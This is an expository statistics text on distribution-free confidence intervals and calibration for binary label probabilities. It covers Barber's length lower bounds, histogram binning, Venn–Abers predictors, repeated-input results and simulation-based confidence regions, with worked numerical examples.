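Barber's first theorem largely rules that out. If C meets the requirement, then for every distribution with nonatomic inputs, C also contains the 0/1 label itself with probability at least 1−α.

This is surprising because a label's probability, unlike the label itself, is not noisy. In the fair-coin case, where π(x) is 0.5 everywhere, a valid 90% interval must contain the next toss 90% of the time. Like a prediction set, it must therefore contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time, and whenever it does, it is the whole range from 0 to 1. If π(x) is 0.2 everywhere, a similar calculation shows that the interval is the whole range at least half the time.

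Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer proved a closely related result in their 2005 book, and Nouretdinov and colleagues had an earlier one in 2001. The book's version implies that a valid interval lies strictly between 0 and 1 with probability at most α. Barber notes that the construction in the book's proof is enough to prove the new theorem too.

Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, prove the same for the median of the label at each input. With labels 0 and 1, this median is the more likely label. Angelopoulos and colleagues state a converse, that a distribution-free prediction interval with 1−α coverage contains the median with probability at least 1−2α. With two classes, a set that leaves out the more likely label misses the true label at least half the time, so a 90% prediction set can leave it out on at most 20% of inputs.

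### Smooth and jagged functions give the same data

Suppose every patient in one study has a 50% risk of falling ill. In a second study, half of the patients have a 20% risk and the other half 80%, with no pattern, so patients with nearly identical records can have different risks. If no record appears twice, the two studies produce data with the same distribution, because in both each new patient falls ill with probability 0.5, independently of the others. An interval close to 0.5 would be right in the first study but wrong for every patient in the second. A distribution-free interval must be valid in both, so even in the first study it has to contain 0.2 and 0.8 most of the time.

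Barber's key lemma generalizes this. At each input x, let Z be a random number between 0 and 1 with mean π(x), drawn independently of the interval given x. If the input distribution is nonatomic, any distribution-free interval must contain Z with probability at least 1−α. In the example, Z is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The first theorem is the case where Z is the label, which is 1 with probability π(x) and 0 otherwise.

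The proof uses a long list, much like the one in the proof about coverage on every large subset of inputs.

1. Draw M inputs from the true distribution P, and next to each input write a value of Z. No input appears on the list twice, because the inputs are nonatomic.
2. Let Q be the distribution that picks an entry from the list at random and gives it label 1 with the probability written next to it. Under Q, the label probability at each input is exactly the written number, so π is now a jagged function.
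3. The interval is valid for every distribution, including Q. Under Q it therefore contains the written number for a new input with probability at least 1−α.
4. The n examples and the new input repeat an entry with probability at most n²/M. If no entry repeats, every input comes with a fresh value of Z, and the chance of label 1 at x averages out to π(x). The data then look exactly like data from P.

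The list can again be as long as we like, so the coverage of Z that holds under Q must also hold under P.

The argument extends to K classes if we treat one label y at a time. The jagged distribution raises or lowers the probability of y at each input and splits the remaining probability among the other labels in the same proportions as before.

### The shortest possible interval

C can cover the label without being long. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the set {0, 0.5, 1} always contains the label but has length zero. To bound the length, Barber applies the lemma to values of Z that are spread over a range.

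Let f(s) be the probability that C contains the number s. The average length of C is the area under f between 0 and 1. Suppose first that π(x) is 0.5 everywhere, and let Z be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its average is also 0.5. The probability that C contains Z is then the area under f. A 90% interval must contain Z with probability at least 0.9, so its average length is at least 0.9.

For a constant label probability t below 0.5, we need a Z with a lower average. If t is larger than α, let Z be 0 with probability 1−2t and uniform between 0 and 1 otherwise. Its average is 2t × ½ = t. By the lemma,

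1 − α ≤ (1−2t) × f(0) + 2t × (average length).

Since f(0) is at most 1, the average length is at least 1 − α/(2t). If t is smaller than α, Barber uses a Z that is 0 with probability 1−2α and uniform between 0 and t/α otherwise. Together these give the bound ℓ(t, α), for t up to 0.5:

- ℓ(t, α) = 1 − α/(2t) if α < t
- ℓ(t, α) = t/(2α) if t ≤ α < ½
- ℓ(t, α) = 2(1−α)t if α ≥ ½

For t above 0.5, the bound is the same as for 1−t. If both t and α are 0, it is 0.

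Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simpler bound, which also holds for numerical labels in a bounded range. With labels 0 and 1 and a constant label probability t, the bound is 2(1−α) × t(1−t), where t(1−t) is the variance of the label. In their proof, they randomly move the label probability at each input up or down by at most the variance. The table compares the two bounds.

| Label probability at every input | ℓ, α = 0.1 | ℓ, α = 0.05 | ℓ, α = 0.01 | Variance bound, α = 0.1 |
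|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

An average length of 0.90 is no better than that of the interval version of the trivial procedure, which returns the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and the empty set otherwise. Barber makes this comparison in the lecture slides *Distribution-free inference*. If we could assume that π is constant, we could pool all the labels. With 10,000 labels and a true value of 0.5, the usual 90% interval would then be about 0.016 long.

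The bound is much smaller for rare events, but so is the probability we want to estimate. At α = 0.1, the bound is 5t for every t up to 0.1, so an interval for a risk of 1% has an average length of at least five percentage points.

### An interval that reaches the bound

If we know t, we can build an interval that reaches the bound and still covers every jagged alternative. For t below 0.5 and α below 0.5, let

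f(s) = 1 − αs/t, or zero where this is negative.

The procedure draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and returns every s for which f(s) is at least U. This set contains each s with probability f(s). Its average length is the area under f, which equals ℓ(t, α).

It covers every alternative because f is a straight line until it reaches zero. The average of a straight line over the values of Z depends only on Z's mean, t, and replacing the line's negative values with zero cannot lower that average. The interval therefore contains Z with probability at least 1 − αt/t = 1 − α, whether Z always equals t or varies widely.

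For t = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the interval runs from 0 to an upper end drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. A closely related interval, the fixed one from 0 to 0.1, follows directly from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average t exceeds t/α with probability at most α. Drawing the upper end at random halves the average length.

If every patient has a risk of 30%, the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1 two times in three. Otherwise it runs from 0 to a random number between 0 and 1, so its average length is 0.83. Such an interval would be of little use to a doctor, but the theorem shows that no valid method has a shorter average length if all patients have this risk and no record repeats.

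### When the label probability varies

In most problems π(x) differs between inputs. The requirement fixes only the overall error rate, so a method can allow more errors where they save the most length. Let a(t) be the error rate among inputs with label probability t. Barber's second theorem states that, for nonatomic inputs, the average length of any distribution-free interval is at least

L_α = the smallest possible average of ℓ(π(X), a(π(X))), over all choices of a whose average is at most α.

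For each value t, the proof considers the Z with average t that the interval misses most often. By the key lemma, these worst-case miss rates average at most α. The argument for constant π then bounds the interval's length at each t.

Sometimes the best choice is the same error rate for every input. For example, if π(x) is 0.98 for half of the inputs and 0.02 for the rest, ℓ is the same for both halves, and the bound for a 90% interval is 0.1.

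In other cases, the errors fall mostly on the hardest inputs. Suppose that 10% of inputs are fair coins and the other 90% have a label probability of 0.001. Allowing a 10% error rate on both kinds gives an average length of about 0.095. The optimal choice reduces this to 0.040, with an error rate of about 80% on the fair coins and 2.2% on the rest. The interval for a fair coin is then empty most of the time, but overall coverage is still 90%. A method with a short average length can therefore fail on most of the cases where the user is least sure.

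If π(x) always lies between t and 1−t, the interval's average length is at least ℓ(t, α), whatever the mixture. For example, if every patient's risk is between 20% and 80%, a 90% interval has an average length of at least 0.75.

These bounds depend only on α and on how the label probabilities are distributed, not on the sample size n, so more data does not lower them. They hold even when π is simple and smooth, because the interval must also be valid for distributions where π is jagged.

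### An algorithm for unknown distributions

Computing the optimal interval for constant π requires knowing t. Barber's six-step algorithm replaces t with estimates and stays valid for every distribution, including those whose inputs repeat.

1. Split the n examples into two halves. Use the first half to train any method that estimates π(x), such as logistic regression or nearest neighbours.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal parts, where M is √(n/log n) rounded up, and put each input into a bin according to its estimated probability. With n = 10,000, there are 33 bins.
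3. In the second half of the data, record each bin's share of the examples and its frequency of label 1. An empty bin gets a frequency of ½.
4. Adjust these numbers cautiously. Increase every bin's share, and pull every frequency towards ½.
5. Divide the error budget among the bins. Choose the error rates that minimise the average of ℓ, using the adjusted shares and frequencies, while keeping the average error rate at α or less.
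6. For a new input, find its bin and draw the random interval described above, with the bin's adjusted frequency as t and the bin's error rate as α.

Pulling the frequencies towards ½ protects the coverage. The line f slopes down from 0, so if the true average in a bin is lower than the t we used, the interval covers more often than needed. It could cover too rarely only if t were too low. For a frequency q below ½, the adjusted value is

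q + √(qb) + b, with a maximum of ½,

where b is 2 log(4Mm/α) divided by the number of examples in the bin, and m is the number of examples in the second half. Frequencies above ½ move down in the same way.

The adjustment is large unless a bin has many examples. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, a bin with 150 examples and a frequency of 5% gets an adjusted value of 36%. At an error rate of 10%, this increases the average interval length for that bin from 0.25 to 0.86. The adjustment to the shares makes the interval longer still, because it uses up the error budget faster.

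The intervals are shorter when many examples fall into one bin. Suppose π(x) is 0.05 everywhere, and the method in step 1 reports the overall frequency of label 1, so that all inputs fall into the same bin. If the observed frequencies are exactly 5%, the average length of a 90% interval is 0.41 with 10,000 examples and 0.26 with a million. The lower bound on the average length is 0.25.

### How close the algorithm gets

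Barber's third theorem covers a fixed set of M bins. It states that the intervals are valid for every distribution and that their average length is at most

L_α + √(2Δ/α) + c √(M log n / (αn)),

where c is an unspecified constant and Δ is the *blur* of the bins. The blur is the average distance between π(x) and the average label probability in the bin of x. It is small if each bin contains inputs with nearly equal label probabilities.

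A corollary covers the full algorithm, in which the data determine the bins. Let E be the average error of the estimates from step 1, meaning the average distance between the estimate and π(x). The average length is then at most

L_α + 2√(E/α) + (c′/√α) × (log n / n)^(1/4),

where c′ is another constant. If the estimates converge to the truth as the sample grows, both extra terms shrink to zero and the average length converges to the lower bound. So L_α is the exact answer for large samples, and the first two theorems can't be improved in that sense.

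Judging by these formulas, the convergence may be slow. With α = 0.1, the term 2√(E/α) is below 0.1 only if the average error is below 0.00025. When a logistic model with ten features is correct, the error of the estimates is roughly √(10/n), so that accuracy would take about 160 million examples, ignoring constants. The formulas give only an upper limit on the length, and the example with constant π shows that actual intervals can be much closer to the bound.

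Bad estimates from step 1 lengthen the intervals but do not reduce coverage, much as in conformal prediction. With perfect estimates, a conformal prediction set is as small as the noise in the labels allows. But the interval for π(x) is still long even with perfect estimates, because of the noise in the labels, although π(x) itself has no noise.

### Good estimates without a certificate

A well-chosen model may estimate π very accurately despite Barber's theorems, and the corollary relies on this possibility. The theorems limit only whether one can prove from the data alone that the estimates are accurate.

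Testing on held-out examples does not solve the problem, because those examples have labels but not label probabilities. Suppose a model estimates that every input has probability 0.5 of having label 1. If every label is a fair coin flip, the model is perfect. If half of the inputs always have label 1 and the rest always have label 0, it is wrong by 0.5 everywhere. Its average squared error against the labels is 0.25 in both cases. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) contrasts this difficulty with prediction sets, whose coverage we can always check on held-out labels.

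Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound for such certificates. Suppose a method reports an estimate of π and a limit on its average error, and that for every distribution the limit is correct with probability at least 1−δ. If the input distribution is nonatomic, then with probability at least 1−δ the reported limit is no smaller than the average of π(x)(1−π(x)). When every label is a fair coin flip, this average is 0.25, so with the same probability even a perfect estimate comes with a reported limit of at least 25 percentage points.

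Lee and Barber show that their lower bound on the length stays the same even if the user knows the input distribution exactly, because the argument relies only on uncertainty about the labels at each input. Unlimited unlabelled data therefore can't shorten the intervals below this bound.

Assumptions about π can make the intervals narrower. If the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and π has a known degree of smoothness s, Angelopoulos and colleagues cite intervals whose width shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+1)) with n examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Here s = 1 means roughly that π has a bounded slope, and smaller values allow rougher functions. A user who doesn't know s has to assume a minimum, and the intervals can't be made narrower when π is smoother than that. Ignoring constants, a million examples give widths of about 0.01 if the minimum is 1, 0.32 if it is 0.1 and 0.87 if it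 is 0.01. Distribution-free validity corresponds to a minimum of zero, where the width doesn't shrink as n grows.

### The link to coverage for each input

When inputs never repeat, no distribution-free prediction set can usefully guarantee coverage for each input, or even for every large subset of inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that confidence intervals for label probabilities have the same limit, because we could use a good interval to build a prediction set with that guarantee.

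We take any prediction set built from separate data and relabel each example 1 if the set misses its true label and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 at input x is then the set's error rate at x, so a confidence interval for this probability is also one for the error rate. Suppose the interval is wrong with probability at most ε. We keep the original set wherever the interval lies entirely below α − ε/δ and return all the labels elsewhere. The result has at least 1−α coverage on every subset that contains at least a fraction δ of inputs.

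With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, we keep the set only if the interval lies below 0.08. Suppose the original set misses the label only 1% of the time at every input. By Barber's bound, an interval with an error rate of 0.001 for a probability of 0.01 has an average length of at least 0.95, so it can lie below 0.08 at most about 5% of the time. The procedure therefore returns every label at least about 95% of the time, even though the original set misses far fewer labels than permitted at every input.

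The argument about indistinguishable data also limits what we can prove about set size. *CHOIR* (2026), a paper on predicting the severity of injuries in car crashes, considers a certified lower bound on the average set size of any rule with a given coverage. If all K labels are equally likely at every input, the smallest possible average size is (1−α)K, which is 9 for ten labels and α = 0.1. But the data look the same as data in which each input has one fixed label, where an average size of 0.9 is enough. The bound must be valid in both cases, so in the first case it can exceed 0.9 no more often than its permitted error rate. *CHOIR* stresses that this result is for one particular distribution and that such a bound might still be informative for others.

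Barber's bound also covers only distributions with nonatomic inputs. Lee and Barber show that intervals can shrink when far fewer than n² inputs account for most of the probability.

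## Which weaker statements about label probabilities can be guaranteed?

A distribution-free interval for π(x) stays long when inputs never repeat, because the data can't rule out a label probability that jumps between neighbouring inputs. An interval for the average label probability over a group of inputs can avoid this problem. Short intervals for π(x) are also possible if the same inputs occur repeatedly in the data.

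### Calibrated probabilities

Let f(x) be a classifier's forecast of the probability that x has label 1. The forecast is *calibrated* if, for every a, the label is 1 with probability a among the inputs with f(x) = a. Meteorologists were the first to study this property, for forecasts of rain.

A calibrated forecast need not equal π(x). If 30% of patients fall ill, a forecast of 30% for everyone is calibrated. A forecast of 90% for a quarter of the patients and 10% for the rest is also calibrated if those groups fall ill at those rates. Gupta and colleagues show that every calibrated forecast divides the inputs into groups and gives each input the frequency of label 1 in its group.

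A finite sample gives only an estimate of the true frequency of label 1 among inputs with the same forecast, so the practical goal is approximate calibration. A forecast is calibrated to within ε at level α if, with probability at least 1−α, it differs from this frequency by at most ε. Ideally, ε shrinks to zero as the calibration data grow.

Write q(a) for that true frequency among inputs with forecast a. Gupta and colleagues connect three statements about it:

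- **Calibration gives a confidence interval.** If f is calibrated to within ε, the interval from f(x) − ε to f(x) + ε contains q(f(x)) with probability at least 1−α.
- **A confidence interval gives calibration.** If we have an interval for q(f(x)), we can use its midpoint as a new forecast. The new forecast is calibrated to within half the length of the longest interval.
- **A distribution-free confidence interval gives a prediction set.** If forecasts never repeat, an interval for q(f(x)) that is valid for every distribution must also contain the label itself with probability at least 1−α.

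The last statement is Barber's theorem with the forecast in place of the input, and the same argument proves it.

Suppose every label is a fair coin toss. The interval must contain 0.5 and the label, each with probability at least 1−α, so it contains both with probability at least 1−2α. An interval that contains both is at least 0.5 long, because the label is 0 or 1. The average length is therefore at least 0.5 − α at any sample size, or 0.4 for a 90% interval.

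### Why continuous rescaling can't guarantee calibration

Most recalibration methods pass the forecast through a smooth increasing curve. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the calibration data, and temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number. These curves never map two different forecasts to the same value, so a calibrated result would provide a short interval for q, which we have just seen can't be guaranteed for every distribution. At α = 0.1, the guaranteed ε can't fall below 0.2 however much data the user collects.

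Gupta and colleagues (2020) state this as a condition on the number of different forecasts. If a method's forecasts become calibrated for every distribution as the sample grows, they can take at most countably many values once the sample is large. A countable set, such as ten bins or all the fractions, can be written as a list, unlike the set of all numbers between 0 and 1. When the forecasts come from a countable set, at least one must have positive probability, so it will eventually repeat.

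In the 2022 revision, Gupta and colleagues prove the impossibility only for one-to-one rescaling, which includes Platt, temperature and beta scaling, and conjecture it for other parametric methods with continuous output. The narrower claim is safer because a forecast could vary continuously on a region containing few inputs, take only ten values elsewhere, and still be calibrated for nearly all inputs.

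Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example of how fragile calibration is for continuous forecasts. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is always 1 in the middle half and always 0 elsewhere. A forecast of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated. Changing it slightly to 0.495 + 0.01x, where x is the input, gives each input its own forecast, so the frequency of label 1 at each forecast is either 0 or 1. The average calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5, although no forecast changes by more than 0.005.

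The usual calibration check would not detect this miscalibration. It sorts forecasts into bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of label 1. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the measured error is only 0.0025, so a low binned error does not prove that the forecast is calibrated.

We can still give a weaker guarantee for continuous forecasts by bounding the average distance between a forecast and the nearest perfectly calibrated one. In the tilted example this distance is at most 0.0025. The bound given by Angelopoulos and colleagues holds for every distribution, but it needs a lot of data to be tight. For a perfectly calibrated forecast, the 95% upper limit is typically about 0.14 with 10,000 examples and 50 bins, and about 0.03 with a million examples and 250 bins.

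### Histogram binning

Histogram binning replaces each forecast with a frequency observed in data.

1. Split the calibration data in two. Use the first part to place the bin edges so that each bin receives about the same share of the forecasts.
2. In the second part, compute the frequency of label 1 in each bin.
3. For a new input, find the bin that contains its forecast and report that bin's frequency.

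Gupta and colleagues give an interval for the true average label probability in each bin. Let B be the number of bins, N the number of examples in a bin, p the observed frequency of label 1 there, and V = p(1−p). The margin on either side of p is

√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N.

For 10 bins and α = 0.1, ln(3B/α) = ln 300, which is about 5.70. A bin with 1,000 examples, 30% of them positive, has V = 0.21. The first term is 0.049 and the second is 0.017, so the margin is 0.066 and the interval runs from about 23% to 37%. With probability at least 90%, all ten intervals are correct at the same time.

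| Examples in the bin | Margin, 30% positive | Margin, 3% positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

If each bin's interval only needs to be right 90% of the time, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the simpler margin √(ln(2/α)/(2N)), which is 0.039 for α = 0.1 and N = 1,000 examples. They also bound the average calibration error of binned forecasts by √(B/(2n)), where B is the number of bins and n is the total number of examples used to compute frequencies. With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.022 for 10 bins and 0.071 for 100, so using more bins makes the reported frequencies less reliable.

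These margins assume that the user fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps adding examples until the interval looks short enough needs an interval that is valid at every sample size at once. Gupta and colleagues provide one, but their formula raises the margin for the bin with 1,000 examples from 0.066 to about 0.17, although they describe the increase as small, which is true of its growth rate. If only the mix of inputs has changed since calibration, weighted frequencies restore the guarantee, provided the weights are known and bounded.

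Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of any recalibration. Temperature scaling may still be better with little data, since it estimates only one number, but the user then relies on its curve having the right shape.

### What a bin average leaves out

Patients in a bin with a frequency of 30% can have different individual risks. Suppose the bin contains equal numbers of men and women, and the men have a risk of 50% and the women 10%. The interval from 23% to 37% contains the bin's average risk but not the risk of either group. More data shorten the interval around 30% but don't reveal the difference unless the user calibrates men and women separately.

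Bin edges add a further distortion, because an input near an edge is grouped with distant inputs on one side and separated from close ones on the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by targeting a weighted average of π around x, with more weight on nearby inputs. To estimate it, we keep each calibration example with a probability that falls with its distance from x, and average the labels of those we keep. The margin is again √(ln(2/α)/(2N)), where N is now the number kept.

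This interval is valid at every x and for every distribution, but its target is a blurred version of π(x). No useful interval for π(x) itself can have that guarantee. How far the blurred version is from π(x) depends on how smooth π is, which can't be verified from the data. The interval is also imprecise when x has few close neighbours. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, even a wide neighbourhood held only about ten of the 10,000 examples, which gives a margin of 0.39.

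### Venn–Abers predictors

*Isotonic regression* is a common alternative to choosing the bins by hand, which is awkward. It fits the non-decreasing function of the forecast that has the smallest squared error on the labels. To do this, it sorts the examples by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever their average labels are in the wrong order. The final groups are the bins, and each bin's value is the frequency of the label among its examples.

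Because the labels help to choose the bins, the frequencies can overfit. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, were responding to evidence that isotonic regression sometimes produces poorly calibrated forecasts. Their method runs it twice for each new input, once with the new input added to the calibration data under label 0 and once under label 1. The output is the pair of fitted values at the new input, p₀ and p₁. ("Abers" comes from the initials of the inventors of the underlying technique.)

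Suppose eight calibration examples, ordered by forecast, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the forecast for a new input falls between those of the fourth and fifth.

- With label 0, the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0, **0**, 1, 0, 1, 1. Isotonic regression merges the third to fifth examples, whose average is 1/3, so p₀ = 1/3.
- With label 1, the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0, **1**, 1, 0, 1, 1. The fifth to seventh examples merge, and their average is 2/3, so p₁ = 2/3.

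Of the two values, the one we get from the true label is perfectly calibrated at any sample size. With the true label, the n+1 examples are exchangeable, as in full conformal prediction. Among the examples with the same fitted value, the fraction with label 1 equals that value. The new example is equally likely to be any of them, so its label is 1 with exactly that probability.

The user doesn't know the true label, though, so can't tell which value is the calibrated one. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues regard the property mainly as theoretical guidance. They use a case with a single bin to show how little it guarantees about accuracy. Suppose the true frequency of label 1 is 30%, and by chance 320 of 1,000 calibration examples have that label. The pair is 320/1,001 and 321/1,001, or about 0.320 and 0.321. The values differ by only 0.001, but both are about two percentage points too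 high.

The theorem still holds in this case because the label determines which of the two values counts as the forecast. In general, the gap between the two values in a single bin shrinks like 1/n, while the error of an estimated frequency shrinks like 1/√n, so the pair is not a confidence interval. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that adding a margin of order 1/√n would make it one, but they have proved a result of this kind only for histogram binning. A wide gap is still a useful warning that one more label could change the forecast a lot.

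Users who need one number can merge the pair. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives the formula

p = m + (p₁ − p₀)(½ − m), where m = (p₀ + p₁)/2,

which moves the midpoint towards ½ by more when the pair is wide. For p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.15, the merged forecast is 0.14. The exact guarantee does not carry over to this number.

The original method also retrains the underlying model under both trial labels, which is slow. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced two faster versions.

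### Beyond two classes

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended Venn–Abers predictors to numerical labels. In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) extended them to any smooth loss function and treated quantiles separately. They call a forecast calibrated for a loss if transforming its values cannot lower the expected loss. For squared error, a calibrated forecast equals the average label among the inputs that receive it.

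Venn calibration tries every possible label for the new input, recalibrates each time, and returns the set of resulting forecasts. The set always contains a forecast that is perfectly calibrated on average over calibration sets. Any binning method works if its output in each bin is the best constant for the data in that bin. With numerical labels, it is often enough to try the smallest and largest possible values.

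The choice of bins determines whether the set is useful. If every example has its own bin, the set contains every possible label, and the calibrated forecast is just the true label. With a single bin, the set is narrow, but every input gets nearly the same forecast. For a sensible number of bins k, the average squared calibration error of each forecast in the set shrinks at the rate k log(n/k)/n, and for isotonic regression the rate is n^(−2/3). These rates require independent data and some regularity conditions, whereas the exact guarantee requires little more than exchangeability.

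Van der Laan and Alaa also address errors that differ between subgroups. They require forecast errors to average to zero under every weighting in a family the user picks. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès imposed the same kind of condition on coverage. With a quantile loss, marginal, group-wise and Gibbs-style conformal prediction are all special cases of Van der Laan and Alaa's method.

Experiments with this version used squared error on six datasets with numerical labels rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sets had an average width of 0.009 on a dataset with 4,354 calibration examples and 18 features, but 0.67 on one with 797 examples and 101 features. Ordinary recalibration to the same family of weightings made the errors worse on four of the six datasets. The calibrated forecast inside the set did at least as well as ordinary recalibration on all six, but identifying that forecast requires knowing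 the label.

### Inputs that repeat

The lower bound on interval length assumes that no input value has positive probability, so it doesn't apply when there are only K possible inputs. If K is small, we can give each input its own bin, and the bin average is then π(x) itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average interval length is at most 2√(ln(2/α)) × √(K/n). For the 32 possible answers to five yes/no questions, 10,000 examples and a 90% target, this bound is 0.20.

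That approach needs many examples of each input. Lee and Barber study the cases between this one and inputs that never repeat. They measure the input distribution by its *effective support size* M, the smallest number of distinct inputs that make up most of the probability. Twenty yes/no questions allow about a million different patient records, but if 10,000 of them describe nearly all patients, M is about 10,000.

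They prove that the length of a distribution-free interval can shrink to zero only if M is much smaller than n². The best possible length then scales like M^(1/4)/√n. The table compares the two rates for n = 10,000, ignoring constants. A value of 1 or more means the interval may be as long as the whole range from 0 to 1.

| Effective number of inputs M | Expected pairs of examples with the same input | One interval per input, √(M/n) | Best possible, M^(1/4)/√n |
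|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 50 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |

In the third row, about 99% of new inputs have never appeared in the data, yet an informative interval is possible in principle.

Suppose a model trained on separate data estimates the label probability π(x) as m(x). Pairs of labels at the same input can show how accurate this estimate is, which single labels can't do. If two examples share the input x and have labels Y₁ and Y₂, their noise is independent, so the product (Y₁ − m(x))(Y₂ − m(x)) has average (π(x) − m(x))². This is the model's squared error at x, with no contribution from label noise.

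The earlier model estimates 0.5 for every input. If all labels are fair coin tosses, the two labels in a pair agree half the time, and the products average zero. If each input has a fixed label, the two labels always agree, and the products average 0.25.

When labels are fair coin tosses, each product is 0.25 or −0.25, so the average over 5,000 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.0035. Errors of up to roughly √0.0035, or 0.06, can therefore go unnoticed. With 50 pairs, errors of up to roughly 0.19 can go unnoticed. The fourth root of M appears because the number of pairs is about n²/(2M) and we take a square root twice. The first comes from averaging, and the second turns a squared error into an error.

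Chance decides which inputs repeat, so the error measured on them is also evidence about the error on inputs that occur once or never. Common inputs repeat more often than rare ones, and Lee and Barber's method allows for this with an upper bound on M. It then applies Markov's inequality, which implies that if the average error is at most Δ, the error at a new input exceeds Δ/0.1 at most 10% of the time. The interval is m(x) plus or minus a margin of this kind. It is valid for every distribution, even if the model is bad or the user's list of likely inputs is wrong, but it is short only if the model is accurate.

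The published method is far from practical. With a million examples spread evenly over a million inputs and a perfect model, its formula gives a margin above 3 for a 90% target, even with the best settings, so the interval is always the whole range from 0 to 1. Lee and Barber acknowledge that the constants may not be optimal and leave a practical algorithm to future work. Their lower bound on the interval's length is also loose. When labels are fair coin flips and inputs never repeat, it is about 0.07, while Barber's is 0.9. Their results determine how the length changes with M and n, but not how long the intervals must be.

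Repeated inputs could also allow finer bins. The method of Gupta and colleagues needs far more examples than bins. Lee and Barber suggest that, with n examples, intervals could cover the average label probabilities of nearly n² bins, with coverage averaged over the bins. By their rate, 10,000 examples and 100,000 equally common bins would give an interval length of about 0.18, ignoring constant factors. Inputs in the same bin would then have more similar forecasts, though patients with the same forecast could still have different risks.

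## Can a confidence region for the whole probability function be exact and still shrink?

Binning gives guarantees only for averages of π, and the method for repeated inputs needs the same input to occur more than once. A third approach builds a confidence region for the whole function π by testing one candidate function at a time. A candidate stays in the region if data simulated from it look like the real data. Tamás and Csáji prove that such regions contain the true function with exactly the chosen probability at any sample size, and that some of them shrink towards it as the sample grows.

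Their labels are −1 and 1, and their target is the average label at x, f(x) = 2π(x) − 1, where π(x) is the probability of label 1. So f(x) = 0 when the two labels are equally likely, and an error of 0.1 in π is an error of 0.2 in f. The description below uses π and labels 0 and 1.

### Testing one candidate

The user picks a class of candidate functions, a method that estimates π from labelled data, and two whole numbers q < m. The test of a candidate g then runs as follows.

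1. Keep the n observed inputs and draw new labels for them from g, so that input x gets label 1 with probability g(x). Do this m−1 times.
2. Apply the estimation method to each of the m−1 simulated datasets and to the real one.
3. For each of the m estimates, compute its average squared distance from g over the observed inputs.
4. Rank the m distances from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random. Keep g if the real data's distance has rank q or lower.

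With m = 20 and q = 19, this drops a candidate only if the real data's distance is the largest of the 20.

Suppose 62 of 100 patients fall ill, and the candidates are the constant functions, which give every patient the same risk. The estimate is then the share who fall ill. To test a risk of 50%, we simulate 19 sets of 100 fair coin tosses. The real share is 12 points from 50%, and a simulated share is at least that far away only about 2% of the time, so the test will probably drop the candidate. To test a risk of 60%, we simulate with that risk instead. The real share is two points away, and about three quarters of the simulated shares are at least as far, so the candidate stays.

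The result also depends on the simulation's random draws. With m = 20, the test drops the 50% candidate about 73% of the time. With m = 1,000 and q = 950, the target is still 95%, but the test drops this candidate almost every time. The region then runs from about 52% to 71%. If 6,200 of 10,000 patients fell ill, it would run from about 61% to 63%.

### Why the coverage is exact

Suppose the candidate is the true function π. Given the inputs, the real labels are independent, and each is 1 with probability π(x). The simulated labels come from the same distribution, so the m datasets are exchangeable, and so are their distances. By the rank lemma from conformal prediction, the real data's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m. The test therefore keeps π with probability exactly q/m, which is 95% for m = 20 and q = 19.

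The proof holds for any sample size, any distribution of inputs and any estimation method. Conformal prediction compares one new example with n old ones, so its precision depends on n. This method compares whole datasets, and the user can simulate as many as needed. It also doesn't require setting aside data for calibration. However, it needs the examples to be independent draws, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

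Exactness alone is easy to achieve, as it was for prediction sets. Csáji and Tamás (2019) introduced the method in *Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification* and pointed out that the theorem also covers "purely randomized" regions, which rank the datasets by the random tie-breaker and ignore the data. Such a region contains every candidate with probability q/m and is otherwise empty. A useful region must also exclude false functions based on the data.

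### Two versions and what they exclude

A false candidate tends to drop out of the region as the sample grows. The estimates from simulated labels approach the candidate, while the estimate from the real labels approaches π, so the real data's distance from the candidate eventually becomes the largest of the m distances.

Tamás and Csáji study two estimation methods. *Empirical risk minimisation* picks the function in the class with the smallest average squared error on the labels. *Nearest neighbours* estimates π(x) by the fraction of the k observed inputs closest to x that have label 1.

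The first version shrinks uniformly. For any fixed distance ε, the whole region eventually lies within ε of π, and the probability that it does not is at most C e^(−λn) once n is large enough. The distance is the root mean squared difference between two functions over new inputs. The exponential rate in the paper's title is for this probability, not the size of the region. In the example of constant risks, a hundred times as much data made the region about ten times narrower, which is the usual rate for estimating one number.

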